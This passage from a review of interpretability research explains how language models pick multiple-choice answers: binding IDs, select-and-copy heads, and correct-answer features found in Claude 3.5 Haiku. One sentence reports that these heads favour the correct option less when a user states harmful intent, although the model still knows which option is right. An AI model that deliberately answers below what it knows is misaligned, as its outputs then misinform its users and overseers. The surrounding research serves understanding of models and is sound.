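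The tags do not depend on the words' positions in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information that the attention heads receive, so that the two names appeared to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed. The vectors also carried over between tasks. With three pairs per prompt, vectors from a task about people and fruit gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for vectors from the capitals task itself and about a third for random vectors.

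But they found a different result for multiple-choice questions. They put the options before the question, so the model had to link each label to its content before processing the question. LLaMA 30B could not do this, so they used Tulu 13B, a model trained to follow instructions, and had it classify film reviews. One prompt began with "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and the other swapped the two letters.

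They copied only the states of each option's last tokens, the "ative" of "Negative" and the space after it. These tokens and the order of the options are the same in both prompts. If the states held only the content and a tag for first or second place, copying them should have made no difference. But the model almost always switched to the other prompt's letters. So these states must hold the letter itself, an arrangement Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

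A head that reads the letter from there is more like the heads Sun and colleagues found at the ends of options than like Chinchilla's correct-letter heads. The experiment covers one model, two options and an unusual format, so it is a counterexample to a universal rule but little evidence about ordinary multiple-choice prompts.

### Order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that binding IDs largely reflect the order in which a text mentions things. Their prompts place seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and then ask what one of the boxes contains. In layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, the states of the box named in the question line up along a direction in order from the first box to the last.

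Moving the state along this direction changes the answer. In one example, the model correctly answered that Box Z contained the coffee. After one step it answered "stone", after two and three steps "map", and after four steps "string", skipping the coat. According to Dai and colleagues, answers repeat or get skipped because each place occupies a range along the direction, so a fixed step may stay within a range or jump over one.

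To check that the direction encodes order and not token position, they put filler such as "I will find out that" at the start of the prompt, which moves every box to a later token without changing the order. The value along the direction was strongly correlated with order and almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler. The value also stayed close to the order of mention when the text said only that the apple, the bell and the boxes were scattered around, without placing any item inside another. The direction therefore encodes which item came second rather than which items belong together. In their later paper, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, steering along a similar subspace still worked after they shuffled the text.

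As with Chinchilla's keys, a code on a straight line would not let an attention head select a middle item, but a slight curve is enough. Suppose the key for place n is (n, −n²) and the query for place m is (2m, 1):

```
query · key = 2mn − n² = m² − (m − n)²
```

The score is highest when n equals m. For the second of four items, the scores are 3, 4, 3 and 0, and after softmax the correct item gets 57% of the attention and each of its neighbours 21%. The first item has only one neighbour, so it gets 72% when it is the correct one. This invented code is far cruder than Chinchilla's, but it shows why a compact code for order would tend to confuse neighbours, especially in the middle of a list.

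### Position mixed with content

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found just such a weakness in the middle of long lists. They studied nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and designed pairs of prompts that separate three ways of finding an item:

| | Pairs in the list | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
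| Prompt 2 | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the whole state at the final position from prompt 2 into prompt 1, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the state holds the position ("second pair"), the model should answer "jam", which they call the positional mechanism. If it holds the name in the question ("Ann"), the model should answer "ale" (the lexical mechanism). If it points directly to the item to retrieve ("pie"), the model should answer "pie" (the reflexive mechanism).

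In longer lists, with 20 groups of three items, position alone determined Gemma-2 2B's answer only near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers were items close to the indicated position, as though the model represented the position only roughly. The other two mechanisms, the name and the direct pointer, compensated for this. A model of the process that combines all three mechanisms predicted next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

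The high position scores in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark may not hold for longer lists, since the questions had only four options and earlier studies had found that position explains lists of two or three groups well. Mueller and colleagues also prepared versions of the colour task with up to ten options. Testing on these would show whether the position swap starts to fail for the options in the middle.

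The reflexive mechanism exists because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", which comes later. A model answering "Who loves tea?" therefore cannot search the names for "tea", and an earlier step has to supply a pointer to Tim. Option labels also come before their content. If the analogy holds, a head selecting the correct label could use its place in the list, a pointer to the letter, or both. This would fit the mixed result for Chinchilla's queries, part of which still worked with new letters while part seemed specific to A, B, C and D.

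Mueller and colleagues' letter swaps do not test for such a pointer. When the inserted letter is L and the receiving prompt has no L, a pointer to L has no target. A successful swap at the final position must therefore involve a code that more directly makes the model more likely to output L. Such a code is closer to a correct-letter head's output than to its query.

### The state and the heads that read it

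All four studies changed the residual stream, and none changed the query or output of a correct-letter head. Feng and Steinhardt only speculate that some attention heads compare binding IDs. Dai and colleagues say they did not find the circuit that uses their subspace. The benchmark allows attention heads as places to look for a variable, but its multiple-choice tests do not use them.

The results still limit what the heads could be doing. If the state at the final position contains the answer's place and not yet its letter, a head that reads this state can only search by place. But many heads and MLPs read the same state, so a swap changes the input to all of them at once.

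One could test a particular head by inserting the position subspace from prompt 2 into that head's query alone. In the planet example, a head that attends by position should then attend to W instead of T and raise the logit of W. If it still attends to T, but the same swap in the whole residual stream makes the model answer W, then other components must be using the position.

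## Twenty-four open models: heads that select an option by its content

In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024) examined individual heads in 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each head's query at the final position with its key at the end of each option, by which point the model has processed that option's content. Some heads matched the correct option more often than the model gave the correct letter.

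The researchers call these select-and-copy heads because each one selects an option by matching its query with a key, then copies information from that position.

### The query-key score

To score an option, they multiply the query at the final position by the key at the line break after the option's content:

```
QK-score of option i = q(t) · k(e_i)
```

Here t is the final position and e_i is the line break after option i. The head's choice is the option with the highest score. In the planet question, if the key at the line break after "Mercury" gives the highest score, the head's choice is Mercury, even if the model outputs a different option's letter.

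This is almost the score that the head turns into attention. The main difference is rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text, so their dot product also depends on the distance between them. Tulchinskii and colleagues use both vectors before this rotation because they want heads that respond to an option's meaning rather than its distance from the end of the prompt.

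The two scores can disagree. Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions and the encoding turns a key by 5° relative to the query for each token of distance. The query is (4, 0), the key after Mercury is (3, 0) and the key after Jupiter is (2, 0):

| Line break after | Distance from the final position | QK-score | Dot product after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 12 tokens | 12 | 12 × cos 60° = 6 |
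| Jupiter | 3 tokens | 8 | 8 × cos 15° ≈ 7.7 |

The QK-score selects Mercury, but the head attends more to Jupiter. In a real head, the encoding rotates many pairs of dimensions at different speeds, so the effect of distance is harder to predict.

Leaving out the rotation doesn't remove all information about position. The state at a line break may already encode that this is the second option, and the key can pass that on. In LLaMA2-7B, the accuracy of the two most reliable heads on MMLU depends heavily on where the correct option is:

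| Correct option | L14 H20 | L14 H24 | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.9% | 30.7% | 73.4% |
| B | 9.0% | 58.5% | 7.9% |
| C | 10.8% | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| D | 60.2% | 14.4% | 28.3% |

Both heads favour certain positions in the list, though not the same ones, whereas a head that responded only to content should do about equally well in every row. The model's own answer is more skewed towards certain positions than either head's choice.

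### Choosing the best head

The models come from families including Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Phi. Tulchinskii and colleagues tested them on about 10,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Besides MMLU and HellaSwag, they used CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension, and HaluDialogue, in which the model picks a suitable reply in a conversation. They also wrote a synthetic task in which the correct option repeats a word from the question, much like the word-matching test for Chinchilla.

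For each benchmark, they computed every head's choices on 5% of the questions, kept the most accurate head and tested it on the other 95%. They compared its accuracy with that of the model's own answer, the option letter with the highest logit. They didn't change the models' weights.

The best of many heads can score well by luck. LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 heads. If each one selected one of four options at random, the best would probably get about 31% of 500 questions right. But that same head would get only about 25% of the remaining 9,500 right, so luck in the selection cannot explain a high score on those questions.

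The researchers then shuffled the contents of the options and counted the questions answered correctly both before and after. With LLaMA3-8B on HellaSwag, the QK-score was right both times on 50.8% of the questions, while the model's own answer was right both times on 15.8%. However, they chose the best head again after shuffling, so the two correct choices may come from different heads. The test therefore measures how stable the whole method is, and is weaker evidence about any one head.

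### Large gains on some benchmarks, almost none on MMLU

The largest gains are striking. On HellaSwag, LLaMA3-8B answered 33.5% of the questions correctly and its best head 60.9%, a gain of 27.4 points. On HaluDialogue, the largest gain in any model was 49.8 points. Typical gains are much smaller, as the results for eleven Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters show. These are for prompts without solved examples:

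| Benchmark | Median gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.7 points | −5.2 to 7.6 |
| CosmosQA | 5.6 points | −2.2 to 28.6 |
| HellaSwag | 8.7 points | −0.5 to 27.4 |
| HaluDialogue | 7.9 points | −4.3 to 23.5 |

On MMLU, five of the eleven models did better with their own answer than with the best head. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that MMLU depends on general knowledge, while the score mainly captures how the question and the options relate in meaning.

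The gains tend to be largest where the model's own accuracy is close to chance. The version of LLaMA3-8B trained to follow instructions scored 67.4% on HellaSwag by itself, and its best head added only 5.1 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the smaller models, sometimes did better than its best head even without solved examples. The researchers suspect that its training included many multiple-choice questions.

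The cloze method, which rates each option's text directly, can also get an answer out of a model that handles letters badly. On versions of the questions with four options and no solved examples, it got 52% on HellaSwag, while the QK-score got 38%. On MMLU they were close, at 38% for the cloze method and 35% for the QK-score.

### More options, other labels and other languages

In the main experiments, every question also had the options "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. These options help to identify heads that ignore the question. A head that always chooses the last option scores 25% with four balanced options, but almost nothing when the last option is never correct. The two extra options also lower the score from random guessing from 25% to about 17%. The heads that did well with six options did nearly as well with four.

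The synthetic task allowed much longer lists of options. With up to 24 options, L14 H24 and L14 H20 still did well, while LLaMA2-7B's own answers fell below chance. Since these questions repeat the word from the correct option, this is good evidence that the heads can find a matching word in a long list, but little evidence about whether they can make harder comparisons of meaning.

Changing the label symbols caused more problems. The four most reliable heads in LLaMA2-7B lost accuracy, although one might expect a head that reads the end of an option not to depend on its label. Another head, L12 H0, stayed accurate with all the label sets. Without the two extra options, L5 H11 did well with punctuation marks as labels but badly with A, B, C and D. The best heads in LLaMA3-8B were much more stable.

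The QK-score alone does not show whether the loss comes from the keys or from the query at the final position. A line break can carry the label's identity, which could affect the keys, but an unfamiliar label may also alter the query.

Tulchinskii and colleagues also tested other languages, but a head could be accurate in two languages while using a separate code for each. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the code is shared. They studied heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that pick out list items meeting a condition, such as being a fruit. When they inserted the query from a prompt in one language into a prompt in another, the model still tended to select the item that the inserted query described. So the query can encode a condition in a form that does not depend on the language.

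### What the heads read and what they write

Tulchinskii and colleagues compared several places where a head might get information about an option. The line break and the full stop after the content worked best. Averaging over all the content tokens worked poorly, so the useful information seems concentrated at the end.

The select-and-copy heads resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers more than its correct-letter heads. Like the content gatherers, they attend from the final position to the end of an option. Correct-letter heads attend to the labels instead, as do the "copy" heads that Rosenthal and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL.

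The label was almost useless in LLaMA2-7B without solved examples. With five examples it became more informative, and the heads that did well there differed from those that did well at the line break. Tulchinskii and colleagues conclude that there may be several types of select-and-copy head, which affect the logits differently. They cite the Chinchilla study to support the poor result without examples, but Chinchilla's correct-letter heads did attend to the right labels in prompts without examples.

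A difference in skill between the two models could explain this. Without examples, LLaMA2-7B scored 26.7% on MMLU, barely above guessing, so its heads had little chance of finding the correct label. With five examples, it scored 43.8%. The label heads may become useful only after examples show the model how to answer with a letter.

The evidence supports the word "select" better than "copy", because the QK-score uses only queries and keys and does not measure what the head writes. A head could pick up the letter from the line break, as the heads that Sun and colleagues studied do, or it could pick up information about the content for later heads to use.

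### Finding the heads without an answer key

Choosing a head by its accuracy requires questions with known answers. Tulchinskii and colleagues also propose a way to find these heads from their attention alone:

```
HeadScore = (average total attention to the line breaks after the options)
          × (share of questions on which the head's top option
             is not the one it chooses most often)
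```

Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to these line breaks and selects the second option on 40% of the questions, more often than it selects any other option. Its HeadScore is 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36. A head that always selects the second option scores 0, and so does one that never attends to the line breaks.

The researchers checked the method on four heads in LLaMA2-7B that they already knew to be reliable. All four ranked in the top 20 of the model's 1,024 heads on the real benchmarks and in the top ten on the synthetic task. The two highest-ranked heads on the real benchmarks were also among the most reliable, but the highest-ranked head on the synthetic task, L14 H4, was not.

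HeadScore narrows the search, but it doesn't measure whether a head chooses the correct option. A head that attended strongly to a randomly chosen option on each question would also score high. A researcher would still need some questions with known answers to learn which of the 20 candidates to trust.

### Does the model use these heads?

A head can predict the correct option without helping the model find it. The QK-score compares the options only with one another, so a head that gives just 0.1% of its attention to the line breaks can still rank the options correctly. Its output would contain almost nothing from those line breaks.

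One of the study's results suggests that this happens often. On a question that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, 22 of the 28 heads in a late layer gave the correct option the highest QK-score. It is unlikely that all 22 serve to select an option. By that depth, the final position probably represents the answer so strongly that traces of it appear in the queries of many unrelated heads.

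The missing position encoding raises a separate doubt, because the model never uses the QK-score as such. To check how much this matters, Tulchinskii and colleagues also chose heads by their actual attention to the line breaks. In LLaMA2-7B without solved examples, the results were close on three of the four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | QK-score | Actual attention |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 33.6% | 34.8% |
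| CosmosQA | 41.4% | 40.6% |
| HellaSwag | 33.0% | 34.8% |
| HaluDialogue | 37.1% | 31.4% |

So the heads' real attention usually carries about as much information as the simplified score. The exception is HaluDialogue, where removing the rotation accounts for a good part of the gain.

To test for a causal role, the researchers removed the ten heads in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B whose attention to the line breaks best predicted the answer, by setting their outputs to zero. As a control, they removed ten random heads from layers 12 to 20, where the best heads are also found, and repeated this five times. Removing the chosen heads sharply reduced accuracy on most benchmarks, sometimes to below chance. Accuracy can fall that low because a model that can no longer identify the answer may choose one of the two extra options, which are always wrong.

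These ablations answer part of the objection. They show that the chosen heads, as a group, matter to the intact model's output, and the missing position encoding is not an issue because the researchers chose the heads by their actual attention. But setting a head's output to zero removes everything it writes, including anything it collects from other tokens, so accuracy could fall because the heads also do some other job. Sun and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3 8B was more specific, because they restored only how one head had divided its attention among the options.

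In some fine-tuned models, removing the selected heads did no more damage than removing random ones. The ablation does not show whether those models have backups that take over or whether the selected heads, though the best predictors, play little part in the answer.

Sen Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries. They took the query from a prompt that asks for the fruit and inserted it into a prompt that asks for the vehicle in a new list of items. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list. When the researchers did this with the whole group of heads, in 86% of cases the model chose the item that the inserted query described. They copied each query before the position encoding, which the model then applied as usual. This shows that a content code in the unrotated query can control a head's actual attention.

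They had found the heads by optimizing the selection to make such transfers work, so a high score partly reflects the search. However, the same heads worked for some conditions the search had not used, scoring 84% for people's professions and 50% for nationalities, but only 4% for rhyming words. The heads overlapped strongly with those for a multiple-choice version of the task, which suggests that models reuse a general mechanism for picking items from a list.

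Transferring the query had little effect when the question came before the list. The model could then check each item as it processed it and store the result in the item's own state. Most multiple-choice prompts, including those of Tulchinskii and colleagues, also put the question first. A select-and-copy head may therefore respond to a stored mark for "this option fits", like the correct-answer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, instead of comparing the question with the option's content. Either mechanism would give the correct option a high QK-score.

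How well a head predicts can also depend on the data. Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, applied a similar score to logical questions with two possible answers. One head in Qwen2.5-1.5B got 71% to 80% right on one dataset but only 24% to 45% on another, where guessing gives 50%. A score of 24% means the head's signal was still related to the answer but usually favoured the wrong one. The researchers warn that biased selection data may favour heads that predict the answer from the form of a question, and they do not claim that their heads are the only ones responsible for the answer.

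### When the head is right and the model is wrong

Tulchinskii and colleagues argue that models often find the correct option in their middle layers and then lose it. For the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, they counted how often the best head and the model's own answer were right:

| Benchmark | Both right | Only the head | Only the model | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.1% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 24.9% |
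| CosmosQA | 79.3% | 8.6% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| HellaSwag | 76.7% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 12.1% |
| HaluDialogue | 48.1% | 15.1% | 6.4% | 30.4% |

On CosmosQA, the head was right on 48% of the questions that the model got wrong, which is hard to explain by chance. On MMLU, the figure was 24%, about what random guessing among the four real options would give on those questions, so it is weak evidence that the model had the correct answer internally but didn't output it. On HellaSwag, the difference between the two middle columns is small enough to be due to chance.

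Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured the same kind of gap without looking at attention heads. They trained linear probes to predict the correct option from the residual stream at the end of the prompt. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the probes beat the model's own answers by only 0.2 points in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the probes won by 19.6 points in Llama and 21.3 in Qwen.

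Besides reading the model's knowledge, these probes can learn regularities in a benchmark. On a test of social bias, where "undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions, Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time and the probes 38% to 51%. Some of the probes' advantage there could come from learning that this answer is common. Choosing one head out of 1,024 leaves much less room for such learning, but still some. On MMLU there is little or no gap with either method, so that result probably does not depend on the method used.

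The heads' choices, counted layer by layer, are messier than they would be if the model simply found an answer and then lost it. In the first layer of the Qwen model, all 28 heads prefer option A. Near the middle, up to 25 of the 28 prefer "I don't know", whether or not the model later answers correctly. When the final answer is right, most heads come to agree on the correct option in the last third of the network. When it is wrong, no option gets much more than half of the heads. Tulchinskii and colleagues describe the wrong answers mainly as a failure to settle on one option, although the best head may still select the right one.

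Much of the gap also seems to come from the answer format. With five solved examples, LLaMA2-7B scored 54.7% on CosmosQA and its best head scored 61.0%. A correction called PriDe, which estimates the model's preference for certain letters and removes it from the output, raised the model's own score to 61.3% without using the heads. On HaluDialogue, however, PriDe added almost nothing, and the head scored 7 points higher than the model. PriDe did badly without examples, which the researchers attribute to the two extra options.

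Asking for a letter immediately may add to the difficulty. *Think, Align, Select* (Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues) reports that the match between queries and keys predicts the answer better when the model first writes out its reasoning.

Results from fine-tuning also suggest that the format causes errors. After the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on HaluDialogue, the model scored 92.3% on new questions without solved examples in the prompt, and its best head scored 90.5%. With one solved example, the model's score fell to 47.4%, but the head still scored 85.8%. The model had clearly learned the task, and the example seems to have disrupted mainly the step from the chosen option to its letter.

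## Claude 3.5 Haiku: heads that respond to a correct-answer feature

The QK-score shows which option's key a head's query matches best, but not why. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split this match into interpretable parts. They found heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that attend to an option because its tokens carry a feature for "correct answer".

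Their example, without its chat formatting, was:

```
In what year did World War II end?
(A) 1776
(B) 1945
(C) 1865
Answer: (
```

Claude answers B. Anthropic researchers had already traced this answer to the label, where a feature for the letter B raises the logit of B at the final position. Their earlier method took the attention patterns as given, so it showed where the letter came from but not why the heads attended to option B instead of A or C.

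### Splitting an attention score into features

Kamath and colleagues describe the residual stream with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild each state as a sum of a few vectors, called features. A feature's activation is the amount of it in that sum. Researchers name a feature by looking at texts in which it is active, so the name "correct answer" may be only roughly right.

For the final position t and an earlier position j, the two states are:

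```
x(t) = Σ α_m f_m + b + e(t)
x(j) = Σ β_n f_n + b + e(j)
```

The vectors f are the features, and α and β are their activations at the two positions. The bias b is the same for every state, and e is the error, the part of the state that the SAE fails to rebuild. A head computes its query from x(t) and its key from x(j), so one can put both sums into the attention score and multiply them out. Leaving out the division by √d, this gives:

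```
s(j) = x(t)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x(j)

     = Σ Σ α_m β_n (f_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K f_n)     pairs of features
       + all terms that contain b           bias
       + all terms that contain an error    unexplained
```

The number in brackets is fixed for each head and each pair of features. If it is positive, feature m at the final position increases the head's attention to tokens with feature n, and if it is negative, feature m reduces that attention. Only pairs in which both features are active contribute, and the researchers list the contributions by size. They call the method QK attribution.

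Suppose that one query feature means "a multiple-choice answer comes next", with an activation of 2, and one key feature means "correct answer", with an activation of 3 at the end of option B and 0 at the ends of the other two. Let the fixed number for this pair be 0.5, and let the query's bias also interact with the correct-answer feature at a strength of 0.5. With these invented figures, and no other terms, the scores are:

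| End of option | Bias × correct answer | Answer due × correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1776) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (1945) | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 4.5 |
| C (1865) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After softmax over these three positions, option B gets about 98% of the attention. If the model didn't have to give a multiple-choice answer, only the bias term would remain, and B would still get 69%.

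QK attribution explains attention scores, but how much a head attends to a position depends on how that position's score compares with the others. A head might attend to 1945 because 1945 scores high or because the other two years score low. The method covers every position and includes negative terms, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the low scores that matter, so they must look for them by hand. The basic formula also leaves out rotary position encoding, which affects the scores in many models but isn't part of the residual stream.

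### Finding the heads behind a connection

A list of feature pairs is useful only for heads that affect the answer. To find these, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to the connection between a feature at one position and a feature at a later position, one layer further on:

```
head loading = β_src α_tgt · a(j) · (f_tgtᵀ W_O W_V f_src)
```

Here f_src is the feature at the earlier position, f_tgt is the feature it helps activate, and a(j) is the head's attention. A head gets a high loading if it attends to the earlier position and its values turn f_src into f_tgt.

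They restrict the calculation to neighbouring layers because information can pass through several heads in a row between features in distant layers, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. With this restriction, their description of the MLPs is no longer linear, so an explanation found on one prompt may hold only for that prompt.

### The hypothesis and what the heads match

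Before this analysis, the researchers had guessed that Claude answers the question in four steps:

1. Some heads copy the letter B from the label onto the token "1945".
2. A correct-answer feature is active on "1945".
3. A query feature at the final position matches the correct-answer feature, so a head attends to "1945" and copies the letter B from there.
4. With this information at the final position, later heads attend to the label B itself.

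The head loadings pointed to a fairly small group of heads. Their QK attributions contained two important interactions, both with the correct-answer feature in the key. One involved the query's bias, and the other involved features that are active when the model has to give a multiple-choice answer. So the heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question.

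The bias is the same on every prompt, so its interaction with the correct-answer feature adds to the score wherever that feature is active. It can therefore be called a general tendency, even though the researchers found it on one question. The heads may not always attend mostly to correct answers, though, because another token may score higher.

The bias interaction resembles the product of the average query and the varying part of the key in Lieberum and colleagues' analysis. In Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, that product did not identify the right label. The two results are compatible because the heads attend to different tokens. A feature marking "1945" as correct can appear on "1945" and later tokens, but the causal mask prevents it from appearing on the label B, which comes earlier.

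The correct-answer feature can therefore explain how a head selects the content in step 3. If later heads attend to the label, as in step 4, something other than this feature must direct them to it.

### Moving the correct-answer feature

To test whether the feature determines the choice, Kamath and colleagues changed its strength in the keys. They weakened it on option B, first alone, then while strengthening it on A, and finally while strengthening it on C. The model's answer changed with the feature, and they report that the experiments validated the mechanism.

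In the invented example, removing the feature from B gives all three options a score of 0, so the head no longer prefers any of them. Adding it to C raises C's score to 4.5. Making both changes is a stronger test than weakening the feature on B alone, because the model should then switch to a specific wrong answer, C. Weakening the feature on B could change the model's answer simply by disrupting the model.

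Changing the feature in the keys changes where the head attends but leaves the values unchanged. A change of answer is then evidence about how the head selects an option. If the whole residual stream at an option were changed instead, the answer could change because a new letter had been written into that option.

The experiment does not pinpoint which token the heads read, because the researchers changed the feature on every token from the start of one option's content to the start of the next option's content. For option A, this covers "1776", the line break and the label B. The heads could be reading the feature from any of these tokens, including the next option's label, which one of Chinchilla's heads attends to.

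The number of heads a researcher must change is also a poor guide to how many the model needs. In another example from the same study, Claude completes a text about Aunt Sally by repeating "Sally" after a second "Aunt". To stop this, Kamath and colleagues had to change the keys of roughly 3–10% of the heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate, like the backup heads that may distort the total effects in Chinchilla.

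The model can answer incorrectly even when a correct-answer feature is present. In a preliminary note in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that these heads favour the correct option less when a user states harmful intent, although the model usually still represents which option is correct.

### A similar mark in two open models

Claude's weights are not public, but Wong and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained a linear probe on the state at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. When trained on school science questions and tested on the colour task, the probe identified the chosen option every time across the middle and later layers, so it had learned more than the wording of one dataset.

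They then changed the states only along the probe's direction. Take two prompts with the same options in the same order but with two labels exchanged:

```
Prompt 1            Prompt 2
(A) white           (B) white
(B) grey            (A) grey
```

White is correct in both, so the answer is A in prompt 1 and B in prompt 2. Wong and colleagues took the probe value from each option in prompt 1 and inserted it at the option with the same label in prompt 2. This gave grey the value of a correct option and white the value of a wrong one. It closed 87% of the gap between the two prompts in the logit of A in Llama, and 45% in Qwen. When the contents had changed places instead of the labels, the figures were 75% and 38%.

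They also tried matching the options by content, so that white received the value of white. This had almost no effect in three of the four cases, and in the fourth it moved the logit of A the wrong way by 28% of the gap. Wong and colleagues conclude that the direction is tied to the label. But a direction that only marks an option as correct would produce much the same pattern, because giving white the value of a correct option changes little when white is already correct.

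So in at least two other models, a single direction at the ends of options has a causal effect on the answer. The effect in Qwen is less than half of what a complete explanation would require, and the experiment changed the residual stream for all components at once, so it did not show which heads read the direction. Sun and colleagues partly address this in their work on persuaded models, where they also found a single direction at the ends of options and showed that it steers particular heads.

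### How an option gets marked as correct

In the question about World War II, the correct-answer feature seems to depend on two groups of features. One is active on "1945" and represents that year as the end of the war. The other is active on the question and represents the end of World War II. Kamath and colleagues could not trace the computation further because most of what reached "1945" from other tokens was in the SAEs' error terms.

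A simpler kind of question gives a more detailed picture. Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the question says red. One might expect the model to work out the banana's color and compare it with the one in the question, but the researchers found no clear evidence of this. They found two sets of heads that compare the stated color with the banana directly:

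| Heads | Attend from the color to "banana" when | Write a feature for |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | The two fit together | A plausible property |
| Discordance heads | The two do not fit | A discordant statement |

These features then activate other features for correct answers or false statements. Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature for yellow and strengthened one for red in the queries of both sets of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one of these heads could change the answer.

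Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that an answer has to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can likewise see that 24 × 4 is not 1,023,331 without working out the product.

The same heads also distinguish "18 + 5 = 23" from "18 + 6 = 23". The features at "23" respond to numbers that are five apart, and the heads compare this with the 5 or 6 in the sum. So the mechanism is not limited to facts about objects.

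If Claude marks options in the same way, a head at "1945" would compare the year with "the end of World War II" in the question and write a signal that they match. This would be consistent with the two groups of features that feed the correct-answer feature. It would also mean the model can recognise the right option without first producing the answer. Nobody has shown that concordance heads do this in multiple-choice questions, and a question with several plausible options may also require comparing them with each other.

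### The same head outside multiple choice

A head found on one question may serve a broader function. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined one of Claude's "answer selection" heads on a broad range of texts, using a tool that displays a head's attention, queries, keys and outputs. None of the texts that most activated the head was a multiple-choice question, which is unsurprising because such questions make up a small part of the data.

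In the cases analysed in detail, the head's values always copy information from the token it attends to, which in a multiple-choice question is the answer's label. The queries and keys vary more. The head helps classify sentiment in one text and follows a dialogue between two speakers in another. The keys have features for content the model has marked as relevant, and the queries have features that are active when the model is about to produce such content.

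Different features are active in each case. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice answers never appears together with the key feature for sentiment. To test whether the head still treats these features alike, Luger and colleagues passed the correct-answer feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The closest were other features that mark relevant content. They are almost at right angles to the correct-answer feature in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close to it.

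Luger and colleagues' best guess is therefore that the head has one general function, and that choosing a multiple-choice answer is one case of it. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of texts and have no description precise enough to test on new ones. "Relevant content" is so broad that almost any attention could seem to fit it.

Another head in their study shows why a few well-explained examples are not enough to establish what a head does. This head attends from the second part of a year to the first, as in 1776, which Claude's tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". Attributions for individual years suggested that it does this for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested every year, it attended strongly only up to 1986. The correct-answer explanation could have similar gaps that no single question would reveal.

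Lieberum and colleagues found the three dimensions in Chinchilla's heads by looking only at the labels of multiple-choice questions, so those dimensions may not fully describe how the heads behave on other text. On general text, the queries and keys of Claude's answer selection head form one continuous cloud without clear clusters, and Luger and colleagues suspect that any full description would need many dimensions.

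### How the two accounts fit together

Chinchilla's and Claude's heads divide the work between query and key in different ways:

| | Correct-letter heads in Chinchilla | Answer selection heads in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens they read | The option labels | The correct option's content and the tokens after it |
| What the query carries | Which item is correct | That an answer is due |
| What the keys carry | Each item's number, partly mixed with its letter | Whether the option is correct |
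| If the correct option changes | The query changes | The keys change |

These descriptions can both be true of one model, though not of the same heads, if the answer selection heads act before the correct-letter heads. In the planet question, a head at the final position would attend to the end of "Mercury" because it is marked as correct, and would retrieve "second option", the letter B or both. A later head would then use this information as its query, attend to the label B and copy the letter into the output.

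Chinchilla's content gatherers are in the right place for the earlier job, since they attend to the ends of correct options and change the queries of the correct-letter heads. Nobody has run all the necessary tests in one model, however, and the evidence for the chain comes in pieces:

| Link in the chain | Chinchilla | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| The option carries a mark for correctness | Not tested | Features found, but their origin is only partly known |
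| Heads select the option by this mark | They attend to the option, for unknown reasons | QK attributions, and changes to the keys on one question |
| The heads bring back the letter or item number | Their output matters, but its content is unknown | Attributions show that they copy the label |
| This information sets the queries of later heads | Path patching | Hypothesis only |
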